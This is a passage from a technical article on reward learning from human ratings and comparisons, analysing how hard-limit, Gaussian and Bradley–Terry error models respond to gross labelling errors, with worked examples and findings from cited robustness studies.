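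The first 100 labels are about 300 billion times less probable at a weight of 0.26 than at 2.28, but the odd label rules out 2.28. A larger feature difference makes this worse, because a reversed label on a pair with feature difference $d$ rules out every weight of $L/d$ or more. When the feature difference in the example is 100, the weight must be below 0.03. The posterior then peaks slightly below zero and gives a probability of about 77% that factual errors make an answer better.

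### Empty posteriors and wrong survivors

If the ratings rule out every reward function, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and there is no posterior to train on. This failure is hard to miss, and someone has to look at the data. It happens in example A for any limit below 12.6. In example B, an error-free model would fail even without the odd label, because the first 100 labels already contradict one another.

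The silent failure is more dangerous. A bad label rules out the true reward, but some wrong reward functions still fit all the labels, so the posterior concentrates on them. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's 1997 textbook, explains that one wrong example is certain to remove the correct answer immediately, but the version space (the set of hypotheses that fit every example) becomes empty only after enough further examples. Until then, the learner has no sign of an error. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the same happens when rewards are inferred from comparisons of robot movements. If the model assumes that labels are error-free, a single false label permanently removes the true reward.

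Later labels can't restore a reward value whose probability has fallen to zero, because each label only multiplies the existing probability. If the probability were tiny but above zero, enough ordinary labels could raise it again. In example B, a thousand more labels on pairs with a feature difference of 1, with 88% of them correct as before, would raise the estimate only to 0.296. They would also shrink the standard deviation to 0.006, so sound data would narrow the posterior around a wrong value.

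The size of an error matters even under a model that assumes no errors. A wrong choice between two nearly equal options rules out the true reward but leaves others very similar to it, because a tiny change in the weights is enough to reverse the choice. A gross error also rules out every reward near the true one.

Efficient questioning makes the silent failure more likely. Mitchell's chapter recommends questions that split the remaining candidates in half. Half of them remain after either answer, so even a wrong answer can't rule out every candidate. With a million candidate rewards, about 20 questions leave only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance that the remaining reward is the wrong one, and no contradiction will reveal the error.

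Flexible reward models have a similar problem. The same chapter considers a learner that can represent every possible rule and so can fit any examples that don't directly contradict each other. A large neural network comes close to this, so an empty posterior is a much less reliable warning for a network than for a model with a single weight.

A developer can still detect some silent failures by checking how well the survivors predict the labels. In example B, a weight of 0.26 predicts about 54 correct answers among the first 100, but 88 were correct. The width of the posterior does not reveal this mismatch.

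### What the assumption offers when it holds

If the limit is correct, elimination never discards the true reward, however the errors are distributed within it. It can also learn quickly. For linear control systems, Li and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of measurements. The usual guarantee for least squares is $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their result requires a tight limit and errors that come close to it often enough. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives a similar condition for nonlinear systems.

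Suppose scalar ratings are distributed uniformly within 3 points of the true reward. After 100 ratings, the interval of rewards consistent with every rating is about 0.12 wide on average, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the mean. After 10,000 ratings, the widths are 0.0012 and 0.068. The interval shrinks this fast because ratings with errors close to the limit rule out the most values. Gross errors have a large effect for the same reason.

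Elimination also ignores how often a behaviour occurs, which helps when most of the data are imperfect in different ways. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from demonstrations, assuming a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. They keep only the rewards compatible with all of these limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) also shows that adding imperfect experts can greatly reduce the number of compatible rewards.

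Kim and colleagues tested their method in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour scored below the optimum under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard probabilistic method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method favours whatever demonstrators do most often, and most of them missed most of the shortcuts. The guarantees of Kim and colleagues' method assume that the stated limits don't exclude the right rewards. If the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data.

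### Wider limits and permitted violations

The natural fix is to raise the limit. Li and colleagues show that if the limit is higher than necessary but no error exceeds it, the surviving set still contains the truth and shrinks to a size proportional to the excess, so some uncertainty always remains. When some errors are gross, a moderate increase can be worse than none. In example A, raising the limit from 3 to 13 turns an obvious failure into one that goes unnoticed.

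Estimating the limit from the data has the same drawback. Li and colleagues start from the smallest limit that leaves at least one candidate consistent with all the ratings, then add a safety margin. In example A that smallest limit is 12.6, so a margin of 0.4 produces the misleading posterior between 12.5 and 13.3. The procedure is sound when every error stays within a common limit, but a gross error raises the estimated limit until the ratings no longer contradict each other.

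A better way to handle rare gross errors is to allow a fixed number of labels to break the limit. *Set-membership localization with probabilistic errors* (Jaulin, 2011) uses this idea to track robots with unreliable sensors. It keeps a candidate position if that position agrees with all but at most $q$ of the measurements. For a single unknown number, this only requires sorting the endpoints of the intervals that the measurements allow, scanning along the line, and keeping the stretches that all but at most $q$ intervals cover. In example A, with a limit of 3 and one permitted violation, the remaining rewards run from −0.4 to 3.3, the same range as without the sixth rating.

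This repair also needs the right limit on the number of bad measurements. In one of Jaulin's simulations, the method allowed 10 bad measurements in any 50, but a constant bias corrupted the angle readings. After ten seconds the method had ruled out every position, which exposed the problem. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that assumes Gaussian errors, continued to report small regions that excluded the robot's true position. In another simulation, the method allowed 60 bad measurements in 100 and at one point received 61. Some positions still remained, so there was no warning. The true position happened to be among them, but the method could no longer guarantee that.

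Xie and colleagues apply the same fix to comparisons. They collect labels in batches of ten and keep any reward that agrees with at least a chosen share of each batch. In a simulated walking task, raising the share of false labels from 0 to 30% lowered their method's score from 459 to 417, while a standard method's score fell from 444 to 277.

They set the permitted share equal to the true share of false labels, which a developer would not normally know. In a separate test with 20% false labels, allowing 30% made little difference, but allowing none hurt performance badly. Their guarantee also requires that no batch exceed its allowance. If each label independently had a 20% chance of being false, about a third of the batches would contain more than the two permitted errors, and ten batches would rule out the true reward about 98% of the time. Larger batches with a higher allowance would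 reduce this risk, but each batch would rule out less.

Another option is to penalize rewards that break a limit instead of eliminating them, as Kim and colleagues do when training neural networks. In a test on arithmetic problems, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use only one of five tools. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the probabilistic method. A penalty avoids irreversible elimination, but developers lose the empty posterior as a warning and have to monitor the size of the violations instead.

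*Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) keeps the set-membership approach but replaces the hard limit on individual errors with a bound on the noise as a whole that holds with high probability. The surviving set still converges to the truth, but its guaranteed size shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ measurements, so the method loses much of the speed that makes a hard limit attractive.

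## Gaussian errors

A Gaussian error model gives every error, however large, a probability above zero, so no label can rule out a reward completely. For scalar ratings, the error distribution is

$$f(e) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-e^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where the standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an error. Most of what the model does with gross errors follows from the square in the exponent.

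### Why the estimate is an average

Suppose $n$ raters score one item whose true reward is $r$, and the prior is flat. Multiplying the probabilities of the ratings and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log p(r \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - r)^2.$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $r$ is $\sum_i (y_i - r)/\sigma^2$. Each rating therefore pulls the estimate towards itself in proportion to its distance, and the pulls cancel when the estimate equals the average rating. If one rating lies $D$ points from the average of the others, it moves the estimate by $D/n$, however large $D$ is.

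The posterior is Gaussian, with variance $\sigma^2/n$. This variance depends on the number of ratings but not on their values, so six raters who agree closely and six who contradict one another produce equally wide posteriors.

In example A, the first five ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so 1 is a reasonable value for $\sigma$. Those five ratings give an estimate of 1.5 with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.4. Adding the sixth rating, 25.5, moves the estimate to 5.5 and the interval to 4.7 to 6.3. The new interval contains none of the six ratings, and the nearest one is 2.9 points from the estimate. O'Hagan and Pericchi criticize this compromise, which a model with heavier tails would avoid by giving the sixth rating little weight.

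The interval is also slightly narrower than before, because it is based on six ratings instead of five. If the sixth rating had been 255, the estimate would have been 43.8 and the interval just as narrow. A system using Thompson sampling would act on these values as readily as if all six raters had agreed.

Sound ratings can eventually correct the error, which they could not do under a hard limit. With $n$ ratings in total, the remaining error is $24/n$. But the interval also shrinks, so if the other ratings keep averaging 1.5, it doesn't include 1.5 again until there are about 150 ratings.

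### What a fixed scale changes

A scale from 1 to 7 rules out the extreme values that a misplaced decimal point could produce, so one bad rating among six can move the average by at most 1 point.

A fixed scale limits the size of each error but not the number of errors. Suppose 5% of raters read the scale backwards and enter 2 when they mean 6. An item that deserves a 6 then averages 5.8, however many people rate it. With a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval around 5.8 excludes 6 after about 100 ratings.

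Reversals that are equally common for all items pull every average towards the middle of the scale and leave the ranking unchanged, but reversals concentrated on one topic can put a good answer below a mediocre one.

The protection is also weaker on a longer scale, such as the 100-point scales on which some raters contradicted themselves by 90 points.

### When the spread is estimated too

Developers rarely know $\sigma$ and often estimate it from the same ratings. With the usual vague prior on $\sigma$, the posterior for the reward becomes a Student's t distribution. It is still centred on the average rating, but its width now depends on how much the ratings vary.

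| Treatment of $\sigma$ in example A | First five ratings | All six ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 1.5 (0.6 to 2.4) | 5.5 (4.7 to 6.3) |
| Estimated from the ratings | 1.5 (0.3 to 2.7) | 5.5 (−4.8 to 15.8) |

The estimate is as wrong as before, but the interval is now about nine times as wide as it was with five ratings. The interval widens as the shift grows, however extreme the bad rating is. For a very large $D$, the shift and the standard error both approach $D/n$, so the sound value stays about one standard error from the estimate. The model therefore fails the first test but passes the second, and a cautious policy could gather more evidence in response to the wide posterior.

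A wider spread also makes the bad rating harder to identify. The estimated $\sigma$ rises to 9.8, so the rating of 25.5 is only 2.03 standard deviations from the average. Among six ratings, none can be more than 2.04 sample standard deviations from their average, however extreme it is. The common rule of flagging anything beyond three standard deviations can't flag any rating unless there are at least 11.

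The warning weakens further if all items share one value of $\sigma$. Suppose ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1, and one rating in a hundred is off by 24 points. The shared estimate of $\sigma$ is then about 2.6, which gives the item in example A an interval from 3.4 to 7.6. That interval still excludes 1.5, and the intervals for items without a bad rating are 2.6 times as wide as they should be.

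### Gaussian errors in comparisons

For comparisons, Gaussian errors lead to Thurstone's model. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, derive its formula from independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ on both items. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

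where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Statisticians call this likelihood "probit". As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the model turns into the error-free rater of the previous section. For any larger $\sigma$, contradictory labels still leave a proper posterior.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate labels assumes that the rater forms a fresh impression for every comparison. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that if one impression of an item carries over to several comparisons, the errors in those comparisons are not independent. Misreading a single answer could reverse several labels, and a model that treats those labels as independent would count one mistake several times.

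To see how the model treats a gross error, choose units in which $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$. When a label contradicts a margin of $m$, its penalty (the negative logarithm of its probability) is approximately

$$-\ln \Phi(-m) \approx \frac{m^2}{2} + \ln\!\left(m\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

for large $m$. The penalty is about 35 at a margin of 8 and 132 at a margin of 16, so doubling the margin nearly quadruples it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it would only about double.

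In example B, the estimated weight after the first 100 labels is 1.17 in these units, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.16. At that weight, the probability of the odd label on the pair with a feature difference of 10 is about one in $3 \times 10^{31}$. Adding the label lowers the estimate to 0.36, a shift of five times the original standard deviation, and halves the standard deviation to 0.08.

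The posterior narrows because the penalty is nearly quadratic in the weight, with curvature close to $d^2$, or 100, and the model treats this curvature as precision. At the new peak, the odd label accounts for about 60% of the posterior's precision, more than the 100 ordinary labels combined.

If the feature difference is 100, the posterior peaks just below zero and gives a probability of about 68% that factual errors make an answer better. The estimate falls no further because the ordinary labels are strong evidence against a negative weight. A single reversed comparison therefore pushes the weight towards zero rather than infinity, as in the implosion that Croux and colleagues proved for logistic regression.

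A weight near zero makes the policy more cautious only if no other feature matters. If the reward also favours confident prose, for example, the policy will optimise for confidence almost regardless of factual errors.

### Squared error in preference training

The Gaussian penalty also appears in training methods that don't mention Gaussian errors. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons, as DPO does, but with a squared-error loss. For each pair, let $h$ measure how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer over that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. IPO minimizes the average of

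$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model stays to the starting model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, show that if the model's log-probabilities are linear in the features and the starting model is uniform, IPO reduces to ordinary linear regression with a closed-form solution. Least squares gives the same answer as maximum likelihood with Gaussian errors, so IPO in effect treats each label as a measurement of $h$ with the value $1/2\beta$ and a Gaussian error.

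The pull of a pair is proportional to $h - 1/2\beta$. If a label is reversed on a pair where the model strongly favours the better answer, $h is large and negative, so the pull is large too. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that under IPO, the influence of such a label grows without bound as the model's preference for the better answer increases. Under DPO, the influence stays bounded if the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded.

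This limit is harder to reach in practice than the theorem may suggest. IPO sets the same target for every pair, so it discourages the very large values of $h$ that would give a reversed label an extreme pull. If $h$ for a pair had already reached the target when someone added a reversed copy, the copy would pull only twice as hard as a pair the model hadn't learned at all.

The problem returns when a pair has high leverage, meaning a large feature difference. In example B with one weight, IPO estimates the weight as $0.76/2\beta$ after the first 100 labels and $0.33/2\beta$ after the reversed label is added. But even a correct label on that pair would have lowered the weight, to $0.43/2\beta$. This is because the earlier weight would give the easy pair a margin 7.6 times the target, and squared error penalizes overshooting as well as mistakes. Most of the fall therefore comes from the large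 feature difference, not from the reversal. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) makes the related point that, in language models, the uniform target strongly dampens the training signal from pairs with a large true margin.

Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, and Ramesh and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model can then fit the data by making the reward gap infinite. A model trained with DPO would then stop producing the rejected answer altogether, no matter how strong the penalty for moving away from the starting model. IPO's finite target prevents this, so IPO does better on the third test than its unbounded influence would suggest.

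### Why people still choose Gaussian models

People assume Gaussian errors mainly for convenience. In *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) observe that practitioners often do so even when the assumption is plainly wrong, because it gives exact formulas for the posterior.

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. As a reward model, it can represent rewards that aren't a weighted sum of features, and it provides uncertainty estimates. If the errors on scalar ratings are Gaussian, the posterior has a closed form. Gaussian errors also make comparisons easier to analyse, because they give a probit likelihood. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that the posterior is then a skew Gaussian process, which can be sampled efficiently, while the logistic likelihood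 has no such analytical result.

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) models each reward as a Gaussian with its own mean and variance to make learning more robust to wrong labels. This is an assumption about the reward, not about how raters err.

Like an average, a standard Gaussian process is sensitive to outliers. Altamirano and colleagues measure the effect of one corrupted observation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posteriors with and without the corruption. This divergence grows with the square of the error, while the posterior covariance doesn't depend on the observed values. *Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2025) shows that when a standard model links several outputs through correlations, one bad observation of one output can distort the others without limit. If a developer models helpfulness and honesty together, a mistyped helpfulness score could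 corrupt the honesty estimates too.

Altamirano and colleagues replace the usual update with one that treats an observation as noisier the further it lies from the prior mean. This bounds the influence of any single observation and still gives exact formulas. They tested the method by corrupting 10% of the observations in four datasets. When all the corruptions pointed the same way, average error on the yacht dataset rose from 0.02 to 0.54 with the standard model and from 0.02 to 0.35 with the robust one. On the energy dataset, the robust model took 4.6 seconds to train, compared with 3.8 for the standard model and 34 for a heavy-tailed one.

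The method depends on a sensible prior mean. In a test on stock prices from a day in 2013 when a false news report caused a brief crash, the method gave almost no weight to the crash prices, as intended. But it also discounted genuine prices from early that morning because they were far from the day's average. A reward model built this way could discount accurate ratings of an unusually good answer.

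Gaussian models are also convenient for active learning, in which the system chooses which items people should rate next. Because the posterior variance depends only on which items have ratings, a developer can calculate how much a new rating will reduce uncertainty before anyone gives it. But a bad rating therefore reduces uncertainty as much as a good one, so the system may select other items next and leave the mistake uncorrected. Altamirano and colleagues tested a related task, searching for the maximum of a function when each measurement had a 20% chance of corruption. The standard Gaussian process chose worse points during the search than the robust version.

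## Logistic errors and the Bradley–Terry model

Assuming logistic errors gives the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use. Its penalty for a label that contradicts a large margin grows in proportion to the margin, rather than with its square as under Gaussian errors. One reversed label on an ordinary pair therefore does little harm. But if the two items have very different features, a single reversed label can cancel the evidence from a hundred correct ones.

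### The pull of one label

Suppose a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, and the current weights give the pair a margin of $m = w \cdot d$, where $d$ is the difference between the two items' features. The label's pull on the weights is the gradient of its log-probability:

$$\nabla_w \ln P(a \succ b) = \bigl(1 - P(a \succ b)\bigr)\,d = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}\,d.$$

The fraction in front of $d$ is the probability of the opposite answer under the current weights. It is close to 0 when the label agrees with a large margin, one half when the margin is zero, and close to 1 when the label contradicts a large margin. Because it never exceeds 1, the term for a label that contradicts a margin of 20 is less than 1% larger than the term for one that contradicts a margin of 5, if the feature differences are equal.

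The feature difference has no upper bound. As Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016) restate in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*, the influence of a wrong label therefore grows without limit as the two items' features move apart. Influence stays bounded for a wrong label on an ordinary pair and for a correct label on a very unlike pair.

When two options differ greatly, a correct label has almost no influence on the estimated weight. At a weight of 2 and a feature difference of 10, the gradient of the log-likelihood has a magnitude of 0.00000002 for a correct label and 10 for a reversed one.

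### Example B under the Bradley–Terry model

In example B, the first 100 labels put the weight $w$ at 1.99, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.31. The odd label is on a pair with a feature difference of 10, and its probability is almost exactly $e^{-10w}$ when $w$ is well above zero. On an ordinary pair, a wrong label is $e^{-w}$ times as likely as a right one, so adding the odd label has the same effect as reversing ten of the 88 correct labels. That leaves 78 correct labels and 22 wrong ones, and the posterior now peaks at $\ln(78/22)$, or 1.27.

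| Feature difference of the reversed label | Peak of the posterior | Standard deviation | Correct choices predicted on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversed label | 1.99 | 0.31 | 88% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 87% |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 78% |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 58% |
| 100 | −0.005 | 0.03 | 50% |

The fall from 1.99 to 1.27 is 2.4 of the original standard deviations, compared with five under Gaussian errors and ten under a hard limit of 3. With a feature difference of 100, all three models estimate a weight of about zero, and the logistic posterior gives a probability of about 64% that factual errors make an answer better.

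The posterior also narrows, as it did under Gaussian errors. The odd label supplied most of the apparent precision in the Gaussian case, but here almost all the extra precision comes from the ordinary labels. A label is most informative about the weight when both answers are about equally likely under the model. The odd label lowers the weight, which makes the ordinary choices closer calls under the model, so each of them counts as stronger evidence. As a result, the original estimate of 1.99 is now three standard deviations from the peak.

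A developer could still notice a problem by comparing the model's predictions with the labels. With a feature difference of 10, the model predicts 78 correct choices on the ordinary pairs, but raters made 88. The odd label also stands out, with a probability of about one in 310,000 at the new weight. With a feature difference of 100, the fitted model gives the odd label a probability of 62%, so it no longer stands out, and the ordinary labels look wrong instead.

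Adding ordinary labels gradually reduces the effect of a single error. With a feature difference of 10, the 95% interval includes 1.99 again after about 250 ordinary labels. But if about one label in a hundred is a similar reversal, the estimate stays near 1.27 and the interval keeps shrinking around it.

Correct labels on easy pairs do almost nothing to offset the reversed one. Suppose raters judge another 99 pairs with a feature difference of 10 and get all of them right. At a weight of 1.27, the combined pull of these labels is about 0.003, against 10 for the reversed label, so the estimate barely changes. An error rate of 1% on easy pairs is therefore enough to lower the estimate, because without an added lapse rate, the Bradley–Terry model can account for such errors only by shrinking the margin.

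### Why the weights shrink instead of exploding

The influence function extrapolates from an infinitesimal amount of contamination. For a reversed label with a feature difference of 100, it predicts that the weight will fall from 1.99 to about −7.5. The actual estimate stops near zero because, as soon as the weight turns negative, the reversed label becomes the expected one and its effect on the estimate fades.

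Croux and colleagues prove a general version of this for logistic regression with $p$ parameters, of which one is an intercept and $p-1$ are slopes. The slopes correspond to the reward weights. Comparisons usually need no intercept, because swapping the two items only changes the sign of the margin.

Their first theorem shows that adding any finite number of outliers, wherever they lie, cannot send the estimate to infinity. Their second shows that $2(p-1)$ well-placed outliers can bring all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero. For a reward with ten features, 20 bad labels are enough, whether the dataset contains a thousand sound labels or a million. The share of bad labels needed for a breakdown therefore falls toward zero as the dataset grows.

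Both proofs use the case where every parameter is zero as a benchmark. Each label then has a probability of one half, so the total penalty for $n$ original labels and $k$ added ones is $(n+k)\ln 2$. The maximum-likelihood estimate cannot have a higher penalty.

The proof that the estimate can't grow without limit assumes that no set of weights fits all the original labels perfectly. Any large set of weights must then get at least one original label badly wrong, and as the weights grow, the penalty on that label alone eventually exceeds the benchmark. In example B, the benchmark with one added label is $101 \ln 2$, or about 70. The total penalty on the 12 dissenting labels exceeds this at any weight above 5.8, so no single added label can push the estimate past 5.8.

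The proof of implosion adds two contradictory labels at a distant point along each feature. Suppose the fitted slopes still stay above some small size. If the boundary where both answers are equally likely is far from one of the added points, the model makes one of the two labels there so improbable that its penalty alone exceeds the total penalty of a model with zero slopes. The intercept could move the boundary close to all the added points, but the boundary would then be far from the original data, and some original label would have too high a penalty. In both cases, setting the slopes to zero gives a better fit. Placing the added points further out extends the argument to ever smaller slopes.

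Only one label in each contradictory pair has to be wrong, so half of the added labels can be correct. Also, $2(p-1)$ is only an upper bound on the number of labels needed. In example B, which has one weight and no intercept, a single reversed label is enough.

Explosion remains possible when someone changes existing labels instead of adding new ones. Croux and colleagues cite Christmann (1994), who showed that replacing enough observations drives any sensible estimator to infinity. The number needed is the number of observations that prevent a perfect fit. In example B, reversing the 12 dissenting labels would be enough. A cleaning procedure that flips every label that contradicts a reward model's prediction could therefore turn a moderate estimated preference into an infinite one.

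### Implosion in small datasets

Croux and colleagues demonstrate implosion on a medical dataset with 39 cases. It records whether blood vessels in the skin of the fingers narrowed after a person breathed in, along with the logarithms of the breath's volume and rate. Before any change to the data, the two estimated slopes are 5.2 and 4.6. The researchers added one case in which the vessels narrowed, set both features to the same value, and varied that value. Large positive values fit the trend and hardly changed the slopes. Large negative values drove both slopes towards zero, and the model's classification accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing.

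They also simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 observations each, with two features whose true slopes were both 0.141. To each dataset they added 11 observations, about 10% of the enlarged sample, with much larger feature values and reversed labels. The average slope estimates fell by more than 80%, to about 0.02. The share of original observations that the model classified correctly fell only from 63.8% to 59.4%.

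A weighted version of the method, which ignored observations with unusual feature values, kept the average error in both slopes below 0.01. But on clean data, its slope estimates had nearly twice the mean squared error of the ordinary method's.

Standard errors don't reveal implosion, because they stay finite when the weights shrink to zero. In Croux and colleagues' simulation, the published biases and mean squared errors imply that the slope estimates varied over a quarter less from dataset to dataset after contamination, even though they were far from the truth.

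Victoria-Feser found the same problem in the standard errors, which contamination generally lowered in her simulations. In one setting, replacing 1% of the values of a single feature with an extreme value made the ordinary method systematically understate its standard errors. A researcher would then be more likely to call an effect significant. Reversed labels alone had less consistent effects. Reversing 1% of the labels biased the estimates with one set of true coefficients, but with another set the estimates stayed almost unbiased when 5% were reversed. She had no explanation for the difference.

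Implosion can also remove a feature from a model altogether. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2018) used the LASSO, which sets weak coefficients to zero, to fit a model with one relevant feature and 999 irrelevant ones. After they added five and then ten outliers, the relevant feature's coefficient became hard to distinguish from the noise. If the same happened to factual accuracy in a reward, the system would train on the remaining features.

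### Leverage in neural reward models

In a neural reward model, the features are the numbers in the final layer, which the network learns to compute during training. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the gradient formula also applies here. For the weights that turn the final layer into a reward, the size of the gradient is exactly the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two items' representations. For the rest of the network, it is at most a constant times this product, provided the network is smooth enough.

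The researchers grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that gradients still grew steadily with the distance between the two answers. In RewardBench's data, the answers in a safety pair tend to be far apart, as when one refuses a request and the other complies. Answers to reasoning questions often differ by a single mistake and lie close together. A reversed safety label would therefore probably produce a larger gradient than a reversed reasoning label. This matters because, in the HH dataset, labels in the harmless part contradict unanimous reward models almost twice as often as labels in the helpful part.

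Layer normalization and gradient clipping, two common ways of stabilizing training, don't solve the problem. Layer normalization gives all representations a similar scale but leaves some pairs much further apart than others. Gradient clipping caps the size of a whole update but doesn't change the relative weight of the pairs within it. The researchers' method, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two representations and multiplies the result by a running average of that distance. On one two-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7% and the average over all categories from 72.3% to 73.6%.

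Xie, Bai and colleagues wanted to strengthen the signal from close pairs and did not test the method on corrupted labels. But dividing by the distance also limits the influence of every label. In example B, the same weighting would leave the estimate at 1.90 whether the reversed label has a feature difference of 10 or 100. However, NormBT gives more weight to close pairs, where raters probably make more slips. This may do little harm in a carefully curated dataset and more in a noisy one.

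Some training methods do the opposite and give more weight to labels that raters were sure about. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a loss that multiplies the usual Bradley–Terry penalty by the strength of the rater's stated preference. If the reward model favours the rejected answer by a margin of 3, the usual penalty is 3.05, and a preference strength of 3 raises it to 9.15. The reasoning, which may well be right, is that raters make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better. But when a preference of that strength is recorded backwards, the error also gets three times the weight.

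### A leaderboard that depends on two votes

Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two language models' answers, ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model. Each vote compares two models, and each model has a single score, so no vote can have an extreme feature difference. A loss to a much weaker model pulls on the scores at most about twice as hard as a loss to an equal, but a handful of votes can still decide the ranking.

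Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated each vote's influence, meaning the effect of removing it, then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to confirm the change. In a dataset of 57,477 human votes, removing two (0.003%) moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. The version that moved up had lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

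These two votes could be gross errors. A language model used as a judge rated both as atypical of what users prefer. But the result depends at least as much on how close the top two models were. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials.

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. The researchers suggest that its expert annotators and better questions may explain this. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between neighbouring models may be larger.

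Sensitivity to removing a few data points differs from sensitivity to gross errors. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020), which introduced the method that Huang and colleagues adapted, attributes sensitivity to removal to a signal that is weak relative to the noise. It can arise in a large dataset with no outliers, even when the model is exactly right. Suppose 10,000 people compare two chatbots, and 5,005 prefer the first. Removing 11 of those 5,005 votes reverses the ranking, although every vote may be an honest judgement. In one of the economics studies that Broderick and colleagues examined, a single observation out of 16,500 determined whether small loans appeared to raise or lower household profits.

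An estimate can also be stable when labels are removed but vulnerable to a new error. In example B without the odd label, removing any one of the 100 labels moves the weight by less than 0.1, yet adding one gross error can bring it to zero. Removal shows only the effect of labels already in the dataset, while a future error could fall on any pair.

A removal check is more useful once the error is in the data. When the odd label has a feature difference of 10, removing it raises the weight by 0.73, whereas removing any ordinary label changes the weight by less than 0.05. The check clearly picks out the odd label, even though the posterior has become narrower. Someone still has to read the two answers and decide whether the label is wrong.

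### When raters almost always agree

The Bradley–Terry model also carries errors from pairs that raters judged to pairs they never saw. Margins add up, so the margin between items $i$ and $j$ equals the margin between $i$ and a third item $k$ plus the margin between $k$ and $j$. In terms of odds, the model multiplies:

$$\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \frac{P(i \succ k)}{P(k \succ i)} \cdot \frac{P(k \succ j)}{P(j \succ k)}.$$

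*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that this makes predictions fragile when some preferences are nearly certain. In its example, raters prefer $i$ to $k$ with probability 0.99 and $k$ to $j$ with probability 0.02. Nobody has compared $i$ with $j$. The odds are 99 to 1 for $i$ over $k$ and 49 to 1 for $j$ over $k$, so the model predicts that raters will prefer $i$ to $j$ about 67% of the time.

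Now suppose training misses the first probability by 1% in either direction. If one model learns 0.9999, the odds for $i$ over $k$ are 9,999 to 1, and it predicts a preference for $i$ over $j$ of 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.) If another model learns 0.9801, the odds are only about 49 to 1, and the prediction is 0.50. The two models make almost the same predictions for the pairs that raters compared, but very different predictions for $i$ over $j$.

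The fragility comes from converting probabilities into margins. Close to certainty, a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in the margin, and the whole change passes on to the unseen pair. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit. They also prove that it affects any model, including Thurstone's, in which the probability of a preference is a smooth, symmetric and increasing function of the margin.

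Gross errors can cause changes of this size. If careful raters would prefer $i$ to $k$ 9,999 times in 10,000, but someone records 1% of the labels backwards, the observed rate falls to about 0.99. The predicted preference for $i$ over $j$ then falls from 0.995 to about 0.67, and collecting more labels with the same error rate will not restore it.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested the effect on a language model with eight billion parameters, using DPO to train it on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, while the rate at which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100%. No example compared the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in the data swung the trained model from almost never choosing the first over the third to almost always choosing it. Some of the large swings occurred where the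 theory did not predict them, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and difficulties in training.

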